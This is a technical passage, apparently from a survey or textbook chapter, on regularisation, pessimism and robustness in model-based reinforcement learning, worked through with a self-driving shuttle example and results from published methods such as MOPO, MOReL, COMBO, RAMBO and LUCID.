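The entry for the Dirichlet prior follows from the pseudo-count formula. For the lower discount factor, the planning equation contains the product γ′P̂, which equals γ[(1 − e)P̂ + e · 0] when e = (γ − γ′)/γ. Each row of the matrix in brackets sums to 1 − e instead of 1, so the matrix describes an agent that leaves the environment with probability e at every step and earns nothing afterwards. The slips average the chosen action's transitions with those of a random action. If rewards depend only on the state, the slips have no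 other effect.

Rathnam and colleagues used this form to predict where each method should do well. Under a uniform prior, any state can follow any other, which suits an environment with many connections between states. A lower discount factor matters most when the agent must weigh a small reward nearby against a large one far away. Slips should help near a disaster, since an agent that might slip does better to keep its distance.

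### When a shorter horizon is the same as a prior

The common form also reveals an unexpected equivalence. Suppose that every row of M is the same list of probabilities m(s′), for every state and every action. The planning equation becomes

V(s) = max over *a* of [ r(s, a) + c + γ(1 − e) Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], where c = γe Σ m(s′) V(s′).

In the solution, c is the same for every state and action. It acts like a bonus added to every reward, so it raises the value of all policies equally and leaves their order unchanged. Dropping it gives the planning equation for the original estimate with discount factor (1 − e)γ. Mixing in a fixed list of next-state probabilities therefore leads to the same best policy as lowering the discount factor, although the policy's value differs between the two. Rathnam and colleagues proved this in 2021 for a uniform M, and *The Unintended Consequences of Discount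 Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to any matrix with identical rows.

The theorem requires the same weight e for every state-action pair. Under a Dirichlet prior with equal pseudo-counts, this holds only if the data contain equally many observations of every pair, a condition that the 2021 paper itself calls "restrictive and unrealistic". When the data are uneven, one can instead ask what prior would reproduce the effect of a lower discount factor. Setting α/(n + α) equal to (γ − γ′)/γ gives

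α = n(γ − γ′) / γ′.

The implied number of pseudo-counts is proportional to the number of observations, so the prior is strongest exactly where data are most plentiful.

Suppose the shuttle's records contain 1,000 cases of keeping speed at a crossing and ten of braking hard. Lowering the planner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 is equivalent to adding 100 pseudo-counts for keeping speed and one for braking. The prior then has a weight of 9% in both estimates, although the estimate for keeping speed is about ten times as precise. A fixed prior worth ten pseudo-counts per action would have a weight of 1% for keeping speed and 50% for braking. The implied prior also has the same distribution over next states for every action, as though braking and accelerating tended to lead to the same state.

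This explains why the best discount factor depends on the amount of data. A fixed number of pseudo-counts has less influence as observations accumulate, but the influence of a lower discount factor doesn't fade unless someone raises it.

### Tests in small environments

Rathnam and colleagues tested their predictions in 2021 on three environments, one for each method. The first is a grid with many links between its states. The second is the cliff walk, a textbook example in which the agent loses 1 point per step and 100 for falling off the cliff. In the third, the agent starts on a line with a reward of 0.1 at one end and 1 at the other. For each setting they generated 5,000 data sets, estimated a model from each, regularised it to varying degrees, and measured how far the resulting policy fell short of the best one in the true environment.

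When the data came from random actions, each method did best where Rathnam and colleagues had expected, although the uniform prior's advantage on the grid was small. When the data came partly from the optimal policy, a different method became best on the cliff walk, and regularisation gradually stopped helping on the line with two rewards. Records of competent behaviour already contain the transitions a good policy needs, so there may be less error left to correct. The amount of data affected the comparison between methods much less than its source did.

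They had also expected the Dirichlet prior to do best on uneven data, since it can regularise each state-action pair separately, but the results were inconclusive. The estimated model's default for pairs missing from the data may have blurred the comparison. It assumed a reward of 0.5 and an equal chance of moving to every state. On the cliff walk, the average reward is never above zero for any pair, so this default made untried actions look attractive.

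A more accurate transition matrix did not always produce a better policy. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen using River Swim, a standard test environment. The agent can drift left to a small reward or swim right against the current to a larger one, and swimming right is the better policy. A model that overstates the chance of making headway still leads the agent to swim right, while a model that understates it by a smaller amount can lead the agent to drift left. Accuracy matters most near the point where the best action changes, and the total error of the matrix doesn't reflect this.

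### A separate weight for every state and action

Since a single discount factor regularises the wrong pairs most, the 2024 paper calculates a weight for each pair. With a uniform prior over S states, the expected squared error of a pair's estimated transition probabilities is the sum over next states of

(1 − e)² P(1 − P)/n + e² (1/S − P)²,

where P is the true probability of the next state. The part that contains n is due to noise in the counts and shrinks as e grows. The other part is the bias from pulling the estimate towards 1/S. The error is lowest when

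e = α\* / (n + α\*), where α\* = Σ P(1 − P) / Σ (1/S − P)².

This has the same form as the weight of a Dirichlet prior, so α\* is the ideal number of pseudo-counts. A uniform prior should get less weight the rarer an outcome is. At a crossing where pedestrians step out with probability 0.2, α\* is 0.32/0.18, or about 1.8, which is close to one pseudo-count for each of the two outcomes. At a crossing where they step out with probability 0.01, it is only 0.04.

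The formula contains the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, so Rathnam and colleagues drew plausible values from the distribution that the data support and chose the weight with the lowest error across them. They compared this method with a uniform prior of fixed strength and a lower discount factor, again over 5,000 data sets each, in River Swim, a random ten-state environment and a small grid world. The fixed uniform prior clearly beat the lower discount factor in River Swim and the ten-state environment, and did about as well in the grid world. The data were only mildly uneven, since they came from random starting states and actions. The separate weights came close to the best fixed strength or beat it.

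Another experiment used a simulator of brain tumours under chemotherapy, in which the policy decides every month whether to give the drug. The lower discount factor and the fixed uniform prior did about equally well, but both led to much worse treatment policies when their strength was badly chosen. The separate weights came close to the best result of either method without tuning, which is useful because small data sets leave few observations to spare for it. The evidence comes from simulations, and most of the environments have no more than sixteen states.

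The separate weights worked poorly for methods that learn values from experience without a world model. Lower discount factors are common in these methods too. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), who named discount regularisation, proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that for some of these methods it is equivalent to a penalty on large value estimates. They found the same weakness in a different form, as the penalty is lighter on states that the agent seldom visits.

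### How a wrong prior does harm

All of these methods add a bias in order to reduce noise, and the bias can outweigh the benefit. If a prior value is wrong by Δ and the data have weight w, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²Δ²,

a formula that Zhang and colleagues use to decide how far to trust their value model. With equal weights on the data and the prior, shrinkage reduces the error as long as the prior value is wrong by less than about 1.7 standard deviations of the noise. Beyond that point the raw estimate is better.

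A confident prior can lead to the wrong decision when the data alone would have led to the right one. Suppose the shuttle's operators know several quiet crossings, where one pedestrian in twenty steps out, and use them as a prior worth twenty pseudo-counts. At the new crossing the true probability is 0.2, and pedestrians step out in exactly four of the twenty recordings. With the counts alone, the estimate would be 0.2 and the shuttle would slow down. The combined estimate is (4 + 1)/40, or 0.125, so the shuttle keeps its speed and loses 0.05 on average. If pedestrians continue to step out at the true rate, the operators need more than forty recordings in total before the policy changes.

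A uniform prior can be just as wrong. In River Swim it gives the agent some chance of jumping from one end of the river straight to the other, which is impossible in the real environment. Rathnam and colleagues compared it with a prior based on knowledge of the river, in which one action always moves the agent left and the other always right. This prior was not quite correct, since swimming against the current sometimes fails, but it produced better policies than the uniform prior or a lower discount factor.

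An error in the prior is most dangerous when it favours actions with little data. Suppose the prior gives every action a value of 0.8, with the strength of ten observations. The agent has tried one action 90 times, with a true value of 0.5, and another ten times, with a true value of 0.4. Even if the data match both true values exactly, the shrunken estimates are 0.53 and 0.60, so the planner picks the worse action because the agent has tried it less. Shrinkage can raise low estimates as well as lower high ones. Rathnam and colleagues note that their method for learning values directly is not a form of pessimism, since its correction can be a bonus or a penalty.

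## Penalising predictions the model is unsure of

Shrinkage can raise the estimated value of an action that the agent has hardly tried. Pessimism avoids this by using a low estimate of an action's return when there is little data about it. Pessimism matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set that it can't add to. If the world model is wrong about an action that the data don't cover, nothing corrects the error before the policy is used.

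### Measuring disagreement

Neural networks have no counts to show where data are scarce. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from the same data but start from different random weights. Where data are plentiful, the networks all fit them and so make similar predictions. Elsewhere, their predictions depend partly on the starting weights and tend to differ. The size of this difference is called the ensemble disagreement and is used as an estimate u(s, a) of epistemic uncertainty.

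Training then takes four steps:

1. Train the ensemble on the recorded transitions.
2. Roll out the policy in the ensemble: start from a recorded state, let the policy choose an action, draw the next state from one of the networks, and repeat for several steps.
3. At each step, compute u(s, a) and replace the predicted reward r with r − λu(s, a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Improve the policy using these penalised rollouts, usually mixed with recorded data, and return to step 2.

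Suppose the shuttle approaches a crossing on an icy morning. In the recordings, drivers nearly always stopped at the crossing, sometimes slowed down early instead, and braked late only on dry roads. Five networks estimate the chance that late braking works on ice as 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. The average is 0.95, and the disagreement, measured as the largest gap between two networks, is 0.08. The table adds figures for the other two actions and shows the penalised values for three penalty strengths.

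| Action | Predicted value | Disagreement | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake late | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Slow down early | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Stop every time | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

If late braking on ice really works only 60% of the time and the other two predictions are correct, slowing down early is the best action. The shuttle chooses it only if λ is between 2.5 and 5. With a weaker penalty it brakes late, and with a stronger one it copies the drivers' habit of stopping.

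### Why a large enough penalty gives a lower bound

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proved that a large enough penalty turns the model's score for a policy into a lower bound on the policy's true return. Suppose the policy runs for j steps in the model and then continues in the true environment. With j = 0 this gives the true return, and as j grows the result approaches the return that the model predicts. Each increase of j by one replaces a single true transition with a modelled one. The model overrates the outcome of that transition by

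G(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where P̂ is the model's estimate and V is the policy's true value. Adding up all the replacements shows that the predicted return exceeds the true return by γ times the discounted sum of G along rollouts in the model. If λu(s, a) is at least γ|G(s, a)| for every state-action pair, the penalties remove at least as much as the model's errors could have added. The penalised return then can't exceed the true return, whichever policy the optimiser picks.

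The agent can't compute G, because it depends on the true environment. But with rewards between 0 and 1, |G| is at most the effective horizon h times the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions. If u is never smaller than this distance, λ = γh is large enough, which equals h − 1, the factor in the simulation lemma. The lemma assumes the model's largest error at every step, while the penalty depends only on u at the pairs the policy visits.

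The lower bound also limits how much the agent can lose by optimising the penalised score. Yu and colleagues show that the learned policy's true return is at least

J(π) − 2 × (the total penalty that π collects in the model)

for any other policy π. The learned policy has the highest penalised return, so its true return is at least π's penalised return. That in turn is at most two penalties below π's true return, one for the deduction itself and one because the model may underrate π. For certainty equivalence, the corresponding loss depended on the model's largest error about any policy. Here it depends only on the penalty along the best policy's own path, so the data need to cover good behaviour but not every alternative.

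### When all the networks make the same mistake

The proof assumes that u is never smaller than the model's error, but ensemble disagreement doesn't ensure this, because the networks can be much closer to each other than to the truth. In the icy example, all five networks learned about late braking from dry roads, so they agree to within 0.08 while their average is wrong by 0.35. A true lower bound would require λ to be at least 4.4. More data may not help if the model is misspecified. If the networks can't tell children from adults at a crossing, they will all converge on the overall rate of 0.1 as data accumulates, which removes their disagreement without correcting the error.

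For models built from counts, it is possible to compute a penalty that is large enough with high probability. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

u(s, a) = √( (S / 8n) · ln(4SA / p) ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of observations of the pair, and p is the accepted probability of failure. With ten states, two actions and p = 0.05, twenty observations give u = 0.68, on a scale where 1 means that the prediction could be entirely wrong. Reducing u to 0.1 takes about 920 observations of each pair. Ma and colleagues found this penalty so cautious that sometimes no policy could satisfy it, and in practice they use an adjustable constant divided by √n.

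Each network in MOPO, the method Yu and colleagues built on their proof, predicts a normal distribution. MOPO sets u to the largest of the predicted standard deviations, so it doesn't use disagreement either. The standard deviation reflects chance as well as the model's lack of knowledge, so MOPO can penalise a random outcome even when the data covers it well. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees".

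They compared it with other penalties on simulated robots. In one task, a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah had to run, as it did in the data. In two others, the data also came from running forward, but the half-cheetah had to jump and a four-legged "ant" had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The table shows average returns. In the last row, the penalty is the model's actual error, which is available only in a simulator.

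| Penalty | Half-cheetah running | Half-cheetah jumping | Ant at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Actual model error | 6,984 | 3,819 | not available |

The practical penalties, disagreement and predicted standard deviation, made almost no difference to the average return when the half-cheetah only had to run. With a two-legged walker, on another task that matched its data, either penalty raised the average return from 1,421 to about 1,920. When the robots had to do something new, the policies failed without a penalty. Both practical penalties gave returns fairly close to those from the penalty based on the actual error, so the networks' shared mistakes had a limited effect on returns in these simulations. Averaging the standard deviations instead of taking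 the largest gave almost the same return for jumping.

MOPO did worse the further the task was from the recorded behaviour. When the ant had to run at 45 degrees, MOPO's return was close to the best in the data, which was 3,169 for that task. At 60 degrees its return was less than half of the best in the data, and at 90 degrees it was negative.

### Three early designs

MOPO's penalty is gradual, so a policy can take a few uncertain steps if they lead back to familiar states with high rewards. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) proposed a hard cutoff in the same month. They classify a state-action pair as unknown if the largest gap between the predictions of four networks exceeds a threshold. An unknown pair leads to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement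 Learning* (2023) describes the two methods as closely related, since MOReL cuts off uncertain behaviour and MOPO reduces its reward.

How much the absorbing state lowers a policy's value depends on when the policy reaches the unknown region. If it does so after T steps, MOReL understates the true value by at most γ^T times the full range of possible values, apart from errors in the known region. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ^T is 0.90 for T = 10 and 0.37 for T = 100. When the data set is large, the same bound, calculated for the best policy, limits how far MOReL's policy falls short of the best one. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case, because the data don't show what happens in the unknown region.

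*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), a later method, has no explicit uncertainty estimate. It trains a network to predict the return that follows each action, lowering the predictions for state-action pairs from rollouts in the model and raising them for pairs from the recorded data. Near the data the two adjustments largely cancel, but in regions that only the model's rollouts reach, the predicted returns fall. Yu, Kumar and colleagues avoided uncertainty estimates because those from neural networks were inaccurate in their tests and led to poor policies, especially when the task required new behaviour. The MOPO paper judged such estimates more favourably. However, COMBO can lower the value of an action whose outcome the model predicts correctly, only because the action is absent from the data.

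All three were tested on D4RL, a set of offline data sets in which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. On twelve data sets from simulated robots, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37 in the results that Kidambi and colleagues collected. MOPO was ahead on all four half-cheetah data sets (averaging 48 against 40), but MOReL did far better on the one-legged hopper (88 against 33) and the two-legged walker (65 against 29). These figures come from separate papers with different evaluation rules. MOPO's scores are for the last version of each policy, while MOReL's are averages over the last hundred versions. Yu, Kumar and colleagues later reported that COMBO had the highest score on nine of the twelve data sets.

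One of MOPO's results is hard to reconcile with its theory. On hopper data that included many expert runs, imitating the recorded actions scored 112, but MOPO scored only 24. According to the theorem, the learned policy should do about as well as any policy whose path the model predicts well, and that should include an expert in the data. The practical version of MOPO evidently did not meet the theorem's conditions on this data.

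*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts MOReL's absorbing state, MOPO's penalty and COMBO's way of updating the policy into one framework, where researchers can swap and combine them.

### Cutting rollouts short

Another option is to end a rollout as soon as the model becomes too uncertain. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to planning with an absorbing state in which every reward is 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, entering that state is the worst possible outcome, so the policy has a reason to avoid uncertainty. But ending rollouts early may encourage the policy to seek uncertainty if rewards can be negative. For example, an agent that loses a point at every step, as in the cliff walk, would reduce its losses by heading for the nearest uncertain state.

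Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply the idea earlier, while the world model is still learning. Their model predicts the motion of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, and trains on sequences in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. Early in training, small errors accumulate along the sequence, which wastes computation and can distort what the model learns. Zymla and colleagues therefore stop a sequence when the disagreement among five prediction heads, small output networks that share most of the model, exceeds a threshold. The sequences last 4 to 32 steps and get longer as the model improves.

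The adaptive model needed 924 prediction steps to become as accurate as a model that always trained on 32-step sequences, which needed 3,250. A model trained on 8-step sequences needed only 1,090, so much of the saving came from using shorter sequences. The 8-step model also had a slightly lower final error over 32 steps, at 0.274 standard deviations against 0.288 for the adaptive model. But over 160 steps the adaptive model had the lowest error of the three, at 0.389, compared with 0.429 for the 32-step model and 0.458 for the 8-step model. These figures are averages over three training runs.

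Zymla and colleagues also recorded the sequence lengths from the adaptive runs and trained new models on the same schedule without measuring uncertainty. These models were equally accurate, so gradually lengthening the sequences was enough to produce the benefit. The disagreement was useful mainly for finding a good schedule without manual tuning.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Zymla and colleagues trained policies in their model with a MOPO-style penalty and varied its weight, λ. Without the penalty, the policies earned a high reward in the model but visited more uncertain states, and their reward in a separate physics simulator was lower than predicted. As λ increased, the predicted reward fell and the gap between predicted and simulator reward shrank. A smaller gap means the prediction is more accurate, but the policy may be no better, since lowering the prediction is enough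 to shrink the gap. Policies trained in the model that had learned from adaptive sequences were not clearly better than those trained in the model that had learned from sequences of a fixed length.

A very large λ makes the reward almost irrelevant. The optimiser then mostly minimises uncertainty, which usually means staying with the most common behaviour in the records. That is harmless if the recorded drivers were excellent, but it defeats the purpose of learning a better policy from mediocre data.

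The theoretical value λ = γh applies only if u bounds the model's error. Yu and colleagues therefore tune λ, making it larger if u underestimates the error and smaller if u overestimates it. On most D4RL data sets, they tried values of 1 and 5 for both λ and the number of rollout steps, and reported the combination that performed best. Choosing the combination this way requires running the policies in the real environment, which someone with only a fixed data set can't do.

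COMBO chooses its settings using only the data set. For each task, Yu, Kumar and colleagues train policies with several settings and keep the setting that gives model-generated pairs the lowest average value relative to recorded pairs. This guards against overestimation but does little to prevent excessive caution, because a stronger penalty tends to lower the values of model-generated pairs further.

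If some interaction with the environment is possible, the agent can adjust the penalty as it learns. Ma and colleagues do this for tasks with a limit on a safety cost, such as the number of collisions. They add the uncertainty penalty to the predicted cost, run the policy for one episode, and change the strength κ by

κ ← κ + a × (observed cost − permitted cost),

where a is a small step size. If the limit is 10, the observed cost is 14 and a is 0.1, κ rises by 0.4. If the cost stays below the limit, κ falls and the policy can become bolder. The method can correct for an overconfident model, but the correction comes after the shuttle has had the extra collisions.

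### Improving the model where it is uncertain

A penalty keeps the policy away from the model's errors but doesn't correct them. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing the model by asking people which of two predicted transitions looks more realistic. Most people know that a robot can't pass through a wall, even if they couldn't steer one themselves. The question has to be about realism because people who are asked which transition is better for the task might choose the one where the robot takes a shortcut through the wall.

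The training rule comes from the methods that language-model developers use to learn from human preferences. Let ℓ(A) be the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to transition A. The rule assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))),

and training adjusts the model to make the observed choices more likely. The model thus learns to give realistic transitions a higher probability. RENEW draws the starting states for its questions in proportion to ensemble disagreement, so it seldom asks about states where the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

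In a 10 × 10 maze, an ensemble trained on 500 recorded transitions per network predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. After 1,600 comparisons, accuracy rose to 93.2% with randomly chosen states and 97.2% with states chosen by RENEW. The difference was smaller in a 20 × 20 maze, where accuracy was 93.2% with random states and 94.9% with RENEW. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 comparisons about random states made the model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. Each comparison carries little information. A model trained from scratch on comparisons needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

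In these experiments, a program with access to the true transitions gave the answers instead of people, so the answers had none of the mistakes that human judges would make. The maze results also measure only the model's accuracy, and don't show how much better a policy trained in it would perform.

Caution creates a further difficulty when the agent can still act in the environment, because a policy that avoids uncertain states collects no data about them, so they stay uncertain. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in imitation learning, where the agent learns from expert demonstrations instead of rewards. Its method, RECON, trains two policies in the same world model. The main policy is penalised for ensemble disagreement, while a separate explorer receives a bonus for it. In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps, in short bursts, and the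 main policy acts for the rest. Only the main policy is used after training.

The explorer could visit states that are unfamiliar but useless. RECON therefore multiplies the bonus by a measure of recoverability. It rolls out the main policy for five steps in the world model, starting from the state where an imagined exploration ends, and checks whether the behaviour looks like the expert's again. For a shuttle that learns from an expert driver, a slight skid would get a high bonus if the main policy could bring the shuttle back into its lane, and a field far from the road would get almost none.

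Chen and colleagues compared RECON with an earlier method, CMIL, which has the same cautious main policy but no explorer. RECON raised the success rate from 41% to 100% in a maze where the agent steers a moving point, and from 30% to 70% for a robot arm closing a tap. It also increased the return of a running walker by 41%. On other tasks the benefit was small or absent. Success at pressing a handle fell from 75% to 70%, and both methods almost always failed at hammering a nail. These results come from three training runs per task, so the small differences may be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues removed the recoverability measure and rewarded all uncertainty, the policies learned about as well at first but did worse later, most clearly in the maze and on the walker.

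## Planning for the worst model in a set

Instead of penalising uncertain predictions one by one, a planner can consider every model that might plausibly be true. These models form the uncertainty set, and a robust policy is one that does as well as possible under whichever model in the set suits it least. Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the basic theory in 2005. In a robust Markov decision process, the task is to find the policy π that achieves

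max over π of min over P in U of J(π, P),

where U is the uncertainty set and J(π, P) is the policy's value when P gives the transition probabilities. If the true environment is in U, the policy's true value can't be lower than this minimum, however many policies the optimiser has compared.

Planning for the worst model doesn't require knowing how likely each model is, so it can handle Knightian uncertainty. It also explains both popular choices in Ellsberg's urn. People tend to prefer a bet on red, which wins with probability 1/3, to a bet on black, which might have no chance of winning. They also tend to prefer a bet on "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, to a bet on "red or yellow", which might win with probability only 1/3. Infra-Bayesianism, covered in a later section, builds on the same rule.

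### The robust Bellman equation

The planning equation needs only one change, a minimum over the next-state distributions that the set allows:

V(s) = max over *a* of [ r(s, a) + γ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ].

In one update, or backup, of this equation at the shuttle's crossing, keeping speed is again worth 1 if the pedestrian waits and 0 if she steps out, and slowing down is worth 0.85. The two emergency stops in twenty recordings give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.32 for the probability that she steps out. Stepping out leads to the worse state, so the minimum is at 0.32, where keeping speed is worth 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0 = 0.68. The shuttle therefore slows down, and the state's robust value is 0.85.

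The robust policy depends on the amount of data, unlike the certainty-equivalent policy, which kept its speed here. If pedestrians had stepped out in 40 of 400 recordings, the interval would be about 0.07 to 0.13. Keeping speed would then be worth at least 0.87, and the shuttle would keep its speed.

This equation is useful because each pass of robust value iteration shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, just as in the ordinary case. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) restate this result in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* and show that, for several common kinds of set, the computation takes hardly longer than ordinary planning.

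### Rectangularity

The equation assumes that the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another, a property called rectangularity. This lets the planner solve a small minimisation in each state. Without rectangularity, the worst model depends on the whole policy, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

One can think of the minimum as the choice of an imaginary adversary. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for every state and action. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. Suppose a fallen tree blocks one of two roads at a fork, and the operators don't know which. Taking an open road is worth 1 and taking a blocked one is worth 0. An (s, a)-rectangular set that allows for either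 road being blocked must also contain the model in which both are, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0. An s-rectangular set can specify that exactly one road is blocked. A shuttle that chooses by coin toss then has an expected value of 0.5 whichever road is blocked, while one that always goes left has a worst-case value of 0. The best policy for an s-rectangular set may therefore have to be random, whereas an (s, a)-rectangular set always has a deterministic best policy.

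Both kinds of set can be too cautious when a single unknown fact affects several states. For example, suppose the pupils of a school all use crossing A or all use crossing B, and pedestrians step out with probability 0.2 at the crossing the pupils use and 0.02 at the other. Keeping speed at both crossings is worth 0.80 + 0.98 = 1.78 in either case, and slowing down at both is worth 1.70. But a rectangular set that allows a probability of 0.2 at each crossing must also allow 0.2 at both at once. The worst-case value of keeping speed is then 1.60, so the shuttle slows down and gets 0.08 less than it would have by keeping speed, whichever crossing the pupils use.

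The excess caution grows with the number of states. If operators have independent data on ten crossings, the chance that all ten true probabilities lie above their 95% intervals is less than one in a quadrillion. Yet the robust policy plans for all ten probabilities to be at the upper ends of their intervals at once. Vineet Goyal and Julien Grand-Clément studied sets in which a few shared factors drive the transitions in many states. Such sets are not s-rectangular, but Kumar and colleagues note that there are still deterministic best policies for them.

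### The shape and size of the set

The simplest sets contain all models within a given distance (the radius) of a nominal model, the best single estimate. How distance is measured determines which errors the policy is robust to. A set based on total variation distance lets the adversary move probability to any state, including states the agent could never reach in one step. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by fixing the probability of impossible transitions at zero.

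A set based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal model, however large its radius, cannot include a model that gives positive probability to an outcome the nominal model gives zero. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move between outcomes, so a shift to a similar outcome counts as a small change even if that outcome is missing from the data.

With a radius of zero, the set contains only the nominal model, so the robust policy is the certainty-equivalent one. A very large radius can make the policy reckless. If the set allows any next state after any action, the worst case is always a transition to the state with the lowest value. Every action then has the same worst-case future, so the planner chooses the one with the highest immediate reward. A shuttle rewarded for speed, for example, would drive over every crossing without stopping.

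The useful range lies in between. At the crossing, a divergence radius above about 0.012 makes the shuttle slow down, and a radius of 0.044 just includes the true probability of 0.2. The operators don't know the true probability, but they can calculate a radius from the number of observations, as with the confidence interval above. When a set contains only a few models, designers often choose them using their own knowledge. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) uses three variants of each simulated robot, such as three lengths for a pole the robot has to balance.

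### Worst case, average and regret

Planning for the worst case is only one way to use a set of models. A soft-robust policy maximises the average value over the set, which requires a weight for every model. A minimax-regret policy minimises its largest regret over the set, where regret is the difference between the policy's value under a model and the best value any policy could have under that model. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax-regret criterion in 1951.

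The three criteria can lead to three different decisions. Suppose the shuttle approaches a crossing on an icy morning, and the operators have one model in which the tyres grip well and one in which they grip badly. Both models have equal weight in the table.

| Action | Good grip | Bad grip | Worst case | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake late | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.725** | 0.20 |
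| Slow down early | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.715 | **0.12** |
| Stop every time | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The worst-case policy always stops, because its criterion doesn't count the value lost when the grip is good. Maximising the average leads to late braking, but would lead to stopping if bad grip had a weight of 0.6. Minimax regret needs no weights and leads to the compromise of slowing down early, but the result can depend on options the agent doesn't take. If stopping were impossible, the best value with bad grip would be 0.58 instead of 0.70. The largest regret would then be 0.08 for late braking and 0.10 for slowing down early, so the shuttle would brake late. Regret is also harder to compute over a sequence of decisions, because the planner needs the value of the best policy for each model in the set.

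Mankowitz and colleagues compared planning for the worst case with planning for the average in nine simulated control tasks. All agents acted in the same unmodified simulator. At each training update, the robust agent used the lowest of the values predicted under three variants of the simulator, and the soft-robust agent used their average. In tests on variants that none of the agents had seen, both did better than a non-robust agent, even when that agent received far more training data. The test variants changed the same kinds of property as the training variants, so the results don't show how the policies would cope with an error the designers had not thought of. The soft-robust agent plans with average transition probabilities, so it maximises the average value only approximately.

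### Training the model against the policy

For a neural network, nobody can list the models in the set and check each one. Adversarial training searches for a bad model instead. RAMBO, which Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes introduced in 2022, does this for offline learning. It first trains a world model on the recorded data, then alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy inside the model. The second changes the model so as to reduce

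λ × (the policy's value in the model) + (the model's prediction error on the recorded data).

Where data are plentiful, making the model more pessimistic would increase the prediction error, so the model changes little. Elsewhere, it can become more pessimistic with almost no increase in error. RAMBO therefore needs no separate measure of uncertainty, and λ takes the place of the radius. But the prediction error does little to prevent absurd predictions in regions without data, and a policy trained to guard against them may be too cautious.

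Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, address this problem for robots that work from camera images. Their world model compresses the images into a latent state, a list of up to about a thousand numbers. Because these numbers have no direct physical meaning, an engineer can't set a sensible limit on disturbances to them, as one could for the strength of a gust of wind. Their method, LUCID, keeps the trained world model fixed and trains a second network to perturb the model's predictions in the way that most harms the policy. Each perturbed prediction must stay within a certain Kullback-Leibler divergence of the original and must rarely lead to latent states unlike those in the training data.

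Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works as follows for the divergence:

1. Set aside some recorded trajectories that the world model has not trained on.
2. At every step of each trajectory, measure the divergence between the latent state inferred from the next image and the model's prediction.
3. Keep the largest divergence from each trajectory.
4. Choose a radius that about 99% of these maxima don't exceed.

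A new trajectory then stays within the radius at every step with at least 99% probability, provided it comes from the same source as the others. A policy that takes the robot into new situations can break this condition.

The first test used a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle while its steering randomly reverses. A safety filter used the world model to decide when to override the driver. The test ran each filter on 1,000 action sequences, half of which would crash the car in the worst case. With the unperturbed model, the car crashed in 11.4% of the sequences. Drawing ten predictions and planning for the least safe reduced this to 6.1%, and LUCID reduced it to 3.8%. When the disturbance pushed the car sideways instead, the crash rates were 21.8%, 3.4% and 2.1%, respectively. In that test, the ten-prediction method also mislabelled 16.2% of safe states as unsafe, compared with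 2.3% for LUCID.

On a real robot arm, LUCID's safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. When the robot used LUCID to choose among several actions its policy proposed, its success rate rose from 35% to 70%. However, the search for the worst perturbation is only approximate. Training applies the two limits as penalties, and the network may miss a perturbation worse for the policy.

### A robot with a biased model

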